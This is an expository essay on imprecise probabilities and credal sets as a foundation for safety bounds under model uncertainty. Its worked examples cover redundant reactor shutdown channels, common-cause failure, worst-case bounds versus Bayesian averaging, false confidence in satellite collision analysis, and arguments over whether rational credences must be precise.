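# Imprecise probabilities as a foundation for safety guarantees under model uncertainty

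## What does a safety guarantee assume?

Imprecise probability describes an uncertain process with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution used in standard probability theory. Statisticians, economists and engineers use it when they have too little evidence to choose a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the chance that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who estimates this chance at 0.75 would have trouble explaining why it isn't 0.7497, while a range is easier to defend because it is a weaker claim.

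A regulator may want evidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails no more than once in so many thousand emergencies. Nobody can produce that evidence without a model of the system, and if the model is wrong, the estimated failure rate can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Engineers can use imprecise probability to account for doubt about the model, by replacing the single model with a set of models and reporting the highest failure probability in the set. How much this helps depends on what an ordinary guarantee assumes.

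### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee consists of a definition of failure, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a *safety bound*, which is a number derived from the model. The claim is that the probability of the defined failure does not exceed this bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides guarantees for AI systems in much the same way, into a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof can make the step from model to bound as certain as any theorem, but it does not show that the model describes the world accurately.

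Regulation often defines failure for critical systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote a definition from aviation, "inability to continue safe flight and landing". Engineers use hazard analysis to work down from such a definition to the properties that each subsystem must have. If they make a mistake, an event that everyone later recognises as a failure may violate none of the written properties. Littlewood and Rushby separate doubt about whether the properties are right from the question of how often a subsystem violates them. This is sensible because a subsystem can rarely violate its written properties and still be unsafe if those properties are wrong.

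The model has to cover the machine's surroundings as well as the machine. The usual measure for a protection system is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails when called upon. It can be thought of as the proportion of failures in an endless sequence of independently selected demands. It therefore depends on which demands occur as well as on the equipment.

### Two channels and a multiplication

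The Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no higher than one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

In a simplified plant, each of the two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and the shutdown fails only if both fail on the same demand. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so both fail together once in a million demands. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent.

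The probability that both channels fail equals the probability that channel A fails times the probability that channel B fails *on a demand where A has failed*. If the channels are independent, this second probability is still one in 1,000. Suppose that engineers have tested each channel separately on a million demands and counted 1,000 failures of each. They know each channel's failure rate very well, but they know nothing about how B behaves on the demands where A fails, because they never recorded the two together.

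B is likely to do worse on demands that A fails on. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, some demands are harder to handle correctly than others, so if A fails, the demand was probably hard, and this raises the chance that B fails too. Two teams can therefore develop their channels without communicating and still produce channels that fail on the same demands.

In an invented example, one demand in 100 is difficult. Each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and never on the easy ones, and on any given difficult demand the two failures are independent. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, so its test record looks the same as before. But the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates.

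Testing both channels on the same demands would help in principle, but it takes very many tests. If engineers see no joint failure in n independent demands, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure probability is below about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million demands without a joint failure, in the same mix that the plant will meet in service. Without such a record, it is easy to show that a redundant pair is more reliable than either of its channels but hard to say how reliable it is, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*. Experiments with separately developed software support this view, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that it would be wrong on its face to claim a joint failure probability of one in a million from two channels that each have a failure probability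 of one in 1,000.

### How a model can be wrong

Independence is only one of the assumptions in a model that can be wrong. The mildest problem is an unknown parameter value. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) covers this problem for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which are models that estimate how often a plant will suffer a serious accident. Analysts have to estimate a PRA's inputs, including component failure rates and the probabilities of human error, from scarce data because most of the events are rare. The data can also be ambiguous, since a maintenance record does not always make clear whether a fault would have stopped the component from working. In the two-channel plant, "once in 1,000" might really be once in 700. According to the NRC, analysts have mature methods for handling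 this uncertainty. They put a probability distribution on each uncertain value and carry it through the calculation.

A wrong structure is worse, because no choice of values can correct it. The NRC uses the term *model uncertainty* when several modelling approaches are available and none is clearly more correct than another. One of its examples is how the seals in a reactor coolant pump behave after a loss of cooling. Another is whether a given accident requires one working pump or two, which changes the logic of the fault tree, the diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. The NRC also lists the treatment of common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one reason, among its modelling assumptions, and the independence of the two channels belongs under that heading. The NRC notes that analysts usually choose one model and build on it. In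 its guidance, the NRC asks them to check whether a credible alternative would significantly change the assessment.

That check covers only the alternatives someone has thought of. The NRC has a separate category, *completeness uncertainty*, for contributors to risk that the model leaves out, and says that risk assessments typically omit the effects of ageing and organisational factors. Analysts can bound the effect of an omission they know about. For unknown omissions, the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins. It also acknowledges that parameter errors and structural errors are not sharply distinct, since changing a parameter's value can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model.

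A model that is right when engineers build it may also become wrong later because the environment changes. If the share of difficult demands in the example rises from one in 100 to five in 100, perhaps because the plant has aged, each channel fails once in 200 demands and the pair once in 2,000, even though the channels themselves are unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that any empirical evaluation assumes that test inputs are sufficiently similar to those in service, and over a long enough period the inputs are likely to shift.

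Some environments also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That estimate may no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Machine-learning researchers study this effect as *performative prediction*, after the paper *Performative Prediction* (2020). The paper's simplest case is a bank that predicts credit defaults. If the bank expects a customer to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

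The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of cases that a model with parameters θ meets after deployment. Engineers collect their test data before the new system is deployed, but the guarantee concerns the distribution that the system will bring about. Fresh data correct for an environment that has merely drifted, until it drifts again, but if the environment reacts to the model, deploying a retrained model can shift the distribution again. Shutdown systems may have this problem too. If one performs well, operators may come to trust it and run the plant closer to its limits, which would make the demands on the system harder to meet.

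### Misspecification, realizability and Knightian uncertainty

*Model misspecification* means that the true process differs from every process the model allows. The independence model of the two channels has two parameters, the failure rates of A and B, and always multiplies them to get the probability that both channels fail. In a plant with difficult demands, each channel might fail once in 1,000 demands and both together once in 10,000. No choice of parameters fits this plant, because the model gives a joint failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000 when each channel's rate is 1 in 1,000. An unknown parameter alone is not misspecification, because the model includes the right value, which can be estimated from data.

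*Realizability* is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses considered. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. For such a reasoner, *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines realizability as the prior giving the true environment at least some probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of what can happen otherwise. An observer assumes that a coin's tosses are independent with a fixed bias, and considers every bias equally likely. If the assumption is right, the observer's estimate settles on the true bias. But suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the observer gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and that side then does not appear at all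 in the next run. The estimated probability of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. *Embedded Agency* lists such oscillation among the problems of reasoning without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages.

*Knightian uncertainty* is the position of a person who has no grounds to assign a single probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) contrasted it with risks that businesses can measure. Champagne producers, for example, lose a nearly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory has no basis for estimating the probability of error, because the decision is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases to count. Knight allowed that the difference is a matter of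 degree, and that people in the manufacturer's position estimate such probabilities anyway.

Misspecification is a fault in a model that its users may not suspect, whereas they can be well aware of Knightian uncertainty. For example, an engineer may know that the two channels could fail together but have no basis for saying how often.

### From one model to a set

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, all treated as possible descriptions of the same process. For example, if we know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 2/3 and 1, the set contains one distribution for each chance in that range. The *upper probability* of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it. For this coin, the upper probability of tails is 1/3.

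The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same picture to safety. If one member has the correct theory, then the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability. This bound holds even if nobody knows which member is right or how likely each is to be right, which is the central idea behind imprecise safety bounds.

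The bound holds only if the set contains the true distribution. If the coin is fair, tails has probability 1/2, and the bound of 1/3 is false. Widening the set doesn't help if it still excludes the true distribution. Suppose engineers doubt the failure rates of the two channels. They let each rate range from one in 2,000 to one in 500, but still assume that the channels fail independently. The worst case in their set is a joint failure once in 250,000 demands. In the plant with difficult demands, the pair fails once in 10,000, 25 times as often, even though both channels' failure rates are well within the range.

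So the guarantee still assumes realizability, meaning that the true process is in the set. But a set can hold far more than a list of hypotheses worked out one by one, because engineers can include every process consistent with what they know. For example, they could include every joint behaviour of the two channels that agrees with the separate test records. That set contains the plant with difficult demands even if no one has thought of difficult demands. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for the people around a system, whom no model is likely to predict accurately. They propose specifying a class of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the safety specification against all of them.

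*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a small example of how this protection can lead a player to forgo higher rewards. A player must choose repeatedly between two slot machines and knows only that their chances of winning satisfy certain interval constraints. A player with a single prior picks whichever machine the prior favours, although the constraints provide no reason to choose one prior over another. A player who guards against the worst case compares the lowest chances the constraints allow, 0.3 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second, and always plays the second. This player stays with the second machine even if the first keeps giving higher rewards, because the setting is adversarial and a machine that has paid well may stop paying.

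## How does a set of probabilities give a safety bound?

Upper and lower probabilities are special cases of upper and lower expectations. A quantity f that depends on the outcome, such as the cost of an accident, has an expected value under each distribution in the credal set M. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) defines the *lower expectation* of f as the smallest of these values and the *upper expectation* as the largest. If f equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of failure, so its upper expectation is the upper probability of failure.

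Write F for failure and P* for the true distribution. The safety bound then takes two lines to prove:

- If P* is in M, then P*(F) ≤ max P(F) over all P in M, because no member of a set exceeds the set's maximum.
- If a larger set M′ contains M, then max P(F) over M ≤ max P(F) over M′, because every member of M is also in M′.

Engineers who add distributions to the set can therefore make the bound looser, but they cannot turn a true bound into a false one.

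Credal sets are usually convex, which means that they contain every mixture of their members. Including these mixtures does not affect the bound, because the failure probability under a mixture is an average of its components' failure probabilities and so never exceeds the largest of them. For the same reason, the maximum always occurs at an *extreme point*, a member of the set that is not a mixture of other members.

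### Prices instead of distributions

The proof assumes that the process has a true distribution. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that can do without this assumption, because it starts from the bets a person will accept. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda describes the theory in terms of gambles, which are rewards that depend on an uncertain outcome. A person's *lower prevision* for a gamble is the highest price below which they commit to buying it, and their *upper prevision* is the lowest price above which they commit to selling it. In standard probability theory the two prices are equal. Walley lets them differ, although philosophers dispute whether a rational person's prices may do so.

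Suppose an insurer trades contracts on the two-channel shutdown system, each paying £1 million if a stated event happens on the next demand. The insurer's upper probability that channel A fails is one in 1,000, so it sells the contract on A for £1,000. It also pays £1,200 for a contract on both channels failing. The joint contract pays out only when the contract on A does, so the insurer loses at least £200 whatever happens. Prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of acceptable trades guarantees a loss. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that a sure loss arises exactly when no distribution satisfies all the person's judgements. The credal set is then empty, so it gives no safety bound.

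*Coherence* is a stricter requirement. Suppose the insurer will sell the joint contract only for £3,000 or more. This doesn't lead to a sure loss, but the insurer already sells the contract on A for £1,000, and that contract pays out whenever the joint contract would. The insurer should therefore accept £1,000 for the joint contract too. Prices are coherent if a person cannot improve any of them by combining other trades they already accept. An incoherent upper probability is thus higher than the person's other judgements justify.

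If a person has a lower prevision L(f) for every gamble f, coherence amounts to three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every positive number λ.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

With a single distribution, the last condition would be an equality. It becomes an inequality because the worst distribution for f may not be the worst for g. Upper previsions satisfy the reverse inequality, so engineers can add the upper probabilities of separate failure modes to bound the chance that at least one occurs. The sum may be too high, because there may be no single distribution that is the worst for every mode.

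The *lower envelope theorem* connects prices to credal sets. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) states that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of some set of distributions, meaning that each price is the gamble's smallest expected value over the set. Smallest expected values are easily shown to satisfy the three conditions. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) explains that the converse follows from a theorem about separating convex sets with planes. For any distribution outside a closed convex set, some gamble has a lower expected value under that distribution than under every member of the set. A complete list of prices therefore rules out every distribution outside the set, so the list and the set contain the same information. The list has to cover gambles as well as events, because different credal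 sets can share the same lower probabilities for events.

Engineers can therefore state their judgements as prices and calculate with distributions. But coherence only means that the judgements are consistent with each other. An insurer who wrongly believes that the two channels fail independently can set coherent prices and sell the joint contract for £1. In the plant with difficult demands, where both channels fail once in 10,000 demands, that contract is worth £100.

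### The tightest bound from partial judgements

Nobody can state a price for every gamble, so engineers usually have a few judgements and want to know what these imply about the probability of failure. George Boole posed this problem in 1854, as Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig recount in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*. Their football example shows that even exact judgements may imply only a range for another probability. Three teams play each other once, and each of the 27 possible combinations of results is given an exact probability. The probability that team X wins the tournament could be anywhere from 0.325 to 0.53, because some combinations leave teams level on points, so the results alone do not determine the winner.

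Walley's general solution is *natural extension*, which gives the tightest bounds that follow from the judgements and coherence alone. With finitely many outcomes and judgements, it is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. For the two channels, let w be the probability that both fail on a demand, x that only A fails, y that only B fails, and z that neither fails. If engineers know only that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the program is:

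```
maximise    w
subject to  w + x = 0.001          (A's failure rate)
            w + y = 0.001          (B's failure rate)
            w + x + y + z = 1
            w, x, y, z ≥ 0
```

Since x cannot be negative, w is at most 0.001, and it reaches this value when x and y are zero. The minimum of w is zero. The joint failure probability is therefore between 0 and 0.001, and the separate test records cannot narrow this range.

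Maurice Fréchet found the general limits in 1935. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The upper limit is reached when every demand that defeats one channel also defeats the other. This can happen in practice. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists fire, flooding, vibration and contamination among causes that can disable several components at once, and cites engineering guidance that such failures can often dominate random hardware failures.

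Not knowing whether the components' failures are related matters much less if a system fails when *either* of two components fails. The probability of at least one failure is between the larger of the two rates and their sum. If each component fails once in 1,000 demands, the range is one to two in 1,000. This upper bound is almost the same as the probability for independent components, whereas the upper bound for the redundant pair is a thousand times the probability under independence.

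Now suppose the engineers add the judgement that B fails in at most 10 per cent of the cases where A fails. In symbols, w/(w + x) ≤ 0.1. This is not linear, but multiplying both sides by w + x gives a linear constraint:

```
            w ≤ 0.1 (w + x)
```

Since w + x is 0.001, w is now at most 0.0001, or one in 10,000. These are the distributions that attain the bounds:

| | Both fail (w) | Only A fails (x) | Only B fails (y) | Neither fails (z) |
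|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest w | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Largest w, failure rates only | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Largest w, with the 10 per cent judgement | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.9981 |

The last row is the plant with difficult demands, so no lower bound would be true of every plant that fits the judgements.

Multiplying by w + x is safe here because A's failure rate is known to be positive. Walley and colleagues warn that the constraint rules nothing out if the condition might have probability zero. Standard programs can then give wrong answers, and they provide algorithms that avoid the problem.

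Every linear program has a *dual*, which in this case works with prices instead of probabilities. The dual solution is a short proof of the bound. Let J be 1 if both channels fail and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if channel A fails and 0 otherwise. In every outcome,

J = (J − 0.1A) + 0.1A.

The 10 per cent judgement means that the expected value of J − 0.1A is at most zero, and the expected value of 0.1A is 0.0001. Adding the two shows that the expected value of J is at most 0.0001. A reviewer can check this bound by addition, without solving the program. Other combinations of the judgements may give a higher bound, but it will still be *sound*, meaning never below the true worst case over the set. Such bounds are useful for large systems, where finding the best combination can take a lot of computation.

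The 10 per cent judgement lowers the bound tenfold, so the safety case now depends on it. If B fails in half the cases where A fails, the pair fails once in 2,000 demands, five times as often as the bound allows, and no one could tell this from the separate test records.

### What independence means for a set

An engineer might want to assume that the channels are independent while being unsure of their failure rates. With a single distribution, independence has two definitions, which are equivalent when the events have positive probability. The first is that the joint probability is the product of the separate ones, and the second is that learning whether A failed does not change the probability that B fails. The two are no longer equivalent when generalised to sets of distributions, and De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, reports that there is no consensus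 on which generalisation to use.

Requiring every distribution in the set to satisfy the product rule conflicts with convexity, because a mixture of distributions that satisfy the rule can violate it. Suppose the failures of channels A and B are independent under two distributions, one giving each channel a failure rate of 1 in 500 demands and the other 1 in 2,000. An equal mixture gives each channel a failure rate of 1.25 in 1,000. The product rule would then give about 1.6 joint failures per million demands, but the mixture gives about 2.1. The channels are dependent under the mixture because a failure of A is evidence that both channels have the higher failure rate.

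*Strong independence* therefore applies the product rule only at the extreme points. The set consists of every product of a possible distribution for A and a possible distribution for B, and all mixtures of these products. This suits an engineer who thinks that each channel has a true failure rate and that the failures are independent. *Epistemic irrelevance* is a weaker condition on the set as a whole. A is epistemically irrelevant to B if learning about A leaves the *range* of probabilities for B unchanged, though B's probability may still depend on A within that range.

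Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, use urns to compare several such definitions. One urn has 5 red balls, 2 white balls and 3 whose colour, red or white, is unknown, so the chance of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. Another has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown, which gives a chance between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone draws a ball from each. The range for the probability that the colours match depends on what we assume about the draws:

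| Assumption | Probability that the colours match |
|---|---|
| Nothing known about how the draws are related | 0 to 1 |
| Independent draws, but an unknown procedure colours any unknown balls afterwards, perhaps jointly | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| First colour epistemically irrelevant to the second | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 |

Irrelevance allows some dependence. Suppose the colour of the first ball determines which of two urns the second ball comes from. Each urn holds 3 red balls, 3 white balls and 4 of unknown colour, but the unknown balls may differ between the urns. If the urn used after a red ball has 3 red balls in total and the urn used after a white ball has 7, the colours match only 30 per cent of the time. Yet an observer learns nothing about the second colour from the first, because the second ball's chance of being red is between 0.3 and 0.7 either way. Irrelevance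 need not hold in the other direction. Learning that the second ball is red widens the range for the first being red from 0.5–0.8 to about 0.3–0.9.

Irrelevance in both directions is still weaker than strong independence. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two variables that each equal 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and otherwise equal 1. The lower bound on the probability that they agree is 1/2 under strong independence, but 5/11 under mutual irrelevance. If a system failed whenever two such signals disagreed, the weaker assumption would raise the upper bound on its failure probability from 1/2 to 6/11.

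For the joint failure of two channels, however, both definitions give the same bound, because under both, B's failure probability stays within its range even when A has failed. If each channel's failure rate is at most one in 500, the bound is one in 250,000, as in the previous section, which is too low for the plant with difficult demands. Engineers who replace strong independence with epistemic irrelevance therefore gain no protection against common causes of failure. For that they need a set that allows B's failure probability to be much higher when A has failed.

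### From bounds to decisions

Someone with a single distribution can choose the option with the highest expected gain. With a credal set, different members may favour different options. Troffaes compares several decision rules on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. These are four of the six options in the example:

| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
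|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Fixed sum | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

*Gamma-maximin* means choosing the option whose lowest expected gain is highest, which here is the fixed sum. The cautious slot-machine player in the previous section followed this rule. *Maximality* means rejecting an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected gain under every distribution in the set. This rule rejects none of the four options. *E-admissibility* means keeping an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. This rule rejects the fixed sum, because at every chance of heads one of the other options has an expected gain of at least 2.4.

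The fixed sum is a poor choice for anyone willing to randomise, because betting on tails with probability 0.2 and hedging with probability 0.8 gives an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. If randomised options are available from the start, the two rules agree.

Regulators often use a simpler test and accept a design if its upper failure probability is below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000. Design X fails between once in 100,000 and once in 500 demands, depending on which distribution is right, while design Y fails once in 2,000 under all of them. Only Y passes, but X is still E-admissible and maximal because some distributions in the set make it the safer design. These two rules identify options that a person could reasonably defend, but such an option may still have an unacceptable worst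 case.

Gamma-maximin is closer to the regulator's test. If only failure matters, it selects the design with the lowest upper failure probability, so if any design passes, the selected one does. But it selects a design even when none is safe enough. If the lowest upper probability is one failure in 50 demands, it still selects that design, whereas a regulator with a limit of one in 1,000 rejects them all. The regulator's limit, however, doesn't help in choosing among the designs that pass, which may differ greatly in cost or in how often they shut the plant down unnecessarily.

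## Why not average over the models instead?

Someone who doubts a model can also give each candidate model a probability and average the results. Suppose an engineer thinks it 90 per cent likely that the two channels fail independently, and therefore fail together once in a million demands. The engineer gives the other 10 per cent to the plant with difficult demands, where both fail once in 10,000. The averaged failure probability is

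```
0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109
```

or about one in 92,000. The worst case over the same two models is one in 10,000, about nine times as high.

Averaging accounts for how plausible each model is, whereas the worst case is the same whether the difficult-demands model has a weight of 10 or 90 per cent. The average also responds to data sooner. If engineers record both channels together on 10,000 demands and see no joint failure, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the difficult-demands model from 10 to 4 per cent, and the average falls to about one in 200,000. The worst case stays at one in 10,000 as long as that model remains in the set. A single probability also lets the engineer compare designs by expected cost, without a special rule for choosing when distributions rank the designs differently.

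However, the average is not a safety bound, because a plant that does have difficult demands fails nine times as often as the average. The average is at least the true model's failure probability multiplied by that model's weight, so if the weight is 10 per cent, the average can be too low by at most a factor of ten. There is no such limit if the true model is one that nobody has thought of, because its weight is then zero.

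### The chance that the argument is flawed

A Bayesian can respond by reserving some probability for the possibility that the whole analysis is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

```
P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)
```

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the assessment's argument A is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

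A bound of one in a million for the shutdown system fares little better. With the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the result depends almost entirely on how likely failure is if the argument is flawed:

| Failure probability if the argument is flawed | Overall failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |
| Certain | 1,001 |

Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine an argument that the RHIC, a particle collider in the US, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing dangerous "strange matter". The argument takes about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw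 somewhere. It was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be left to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before anyone pointed this out, though the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate, because it concerns how a system behaves if our account of its behaviour is wrong. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they see no grounds for such a low figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the probability of a black-hole disaster at this collider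 below 10⁻⁴⁰, but any realistic chance of an error in the physics is larger than that.

Doubt about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it will usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, since both would have to be flawed. But both arguments can rely on the same mistaken theory, just as the same demand can be difficult for two channels.

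The formula also applies to bounds from credal sets, with A meaning that the set contains the true distribution. If the worst case in the set is one in 10,000 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the true distribution lies outside it, the overall failure probability could be as high as 11 in 10,000. Someone using imprecise probabilities can let P(X | not A) range from zero to one and report the resulting range. A precise Bayesian has to choose a single value with hardly any evidence, and the average depends on that choice.

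### Poor data and false confidence

It may seem harmless to choose such numbers if the choice is neutral and data follow. Satellite operators have found otherwise. They estimate the paths of two objects from noisy tracking data and compute the probability that the objects will pass close enough to collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine what happens to this probability as the tracking gets worse. Let R be the combined radius of the objects, and suppose the best estimate is that they will miss each other by 5R. With normally distributed errors of equal size in each direction, the results are:

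| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.2% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% |
| 20R | 0.12% |
| 160R | 0.002% |

As the error grows, the probability rises at first, because a collision becomes easier to reconcile with the estimate. It then falls, because the distribution spreads so widely that hardly any of it lies within the small region where the objects collide. If the standard deviation is S, the computed probability cannot exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), even if the best estimate is a direct hit. At S = 10R the maximum is 0.5 per cent, so the operator is always at least 99.5 per cent confident of safety. Errors this large are normal, since satellites are metres across and their positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres.

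A lower alarm threshold only partly solves the problem. The NASA team that Balch and colleagues discuss treated probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. That threshold catches 91 per cent of head-on collisions at S = 10R, 65 per cent at S = 20R, and none above about S = 34R.

Their *false confidence theorem* generalises the problem. It covers any method that turns data into a posterior distribution (a distribution over the unknown quantity after seeing the data) with a bounded density. For every true value θ and all α and p between 0 and 1, some false statement about θ gets a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of possible data sets. The proof uses a region around θ so small that the posterior rarely gives it a probability above α. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, but it nearly always gets a probability of at least 1 − α.

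A commenter on *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian Reasoning* finds nothing paradoxical in this, because if you draw a small enough circle around a bullet hole, you would have been almost certain beforehand that the bullet would land outside it. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense obvious that such statements exist, but shows that the problem also affects less contrived ones. With normal errors and a flat prior, which favours no value over another, it affects statements that the true value lies outside a convex region when it is on the region's boundary. "The satellites will miss" is a statement of this kind, because the collision region is a disc. In one of his examples, the posterior probability of the false statement is always above 0.6.

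How much this counts against averaging depends on where the prior comes from. Morris, Hejduk and Newman show in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the usual collision probability relies on a hidden uniform prior, which treats every position at closest approach as equally likely. This prior may be a reasonable description of ignorance without matching how often each position occurs. If a prior did match the real frequencies, about one in 1,000 encounters with a computed probability of one in 1,000 would end in a collision. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) likewise limits the objection to cases without genuine prior probabilities. The theorem is therefore a reason not to present a posterior built on a default prior as a failure rate, but it does not show that Bayesian reasoning is inconsistent.

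Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with 99.9 per cent confidence, and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap. If the errors are normal and unbiased, this caps the chance of collision at about 0.23 per cent wherever the satellites really are, but the cap may not hold if that error model is wrong. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, object to such caution because manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt missions, while about 92 per cent of the objects that could disable a satellite in low orbit are too small to track. NASA presumes a miss unless the computed probability exceeds one in 10,000.

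Some statisticians try to avoid false confidence while keeping a single distribution. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) simulates two satellites that are barely on a collision course, with a distribution built to give a miss more than 95 per cent confidence in only 5 per cent of data sets, however noisy the data. *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) replies that this works only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is more than 2". When the true distance is 2, the same distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. Martin's alternative, possibilistic inferential models, does not require the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to one.

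### Must a rational person have precise probabilities?

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief a *credence*. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person's credences are always precise. Suppose someone's credence in a proposition H spans the range from 10 to 80 per cent. They care only about money, and they know in advance that they will be offered Bet A and then immediately Bet B, with no new evidence about H in between:

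| | If H is true | If H is false | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Elga's argument has three premises:

1. A perfectly rational person in this position accepts at least one bet, because refusing both is certain to leave them $5 worse off than accepting both.
2. If imprecise credences can be rational, there must be an acceptable rule for how they constrain choices.
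3. No such rule is acceptable.

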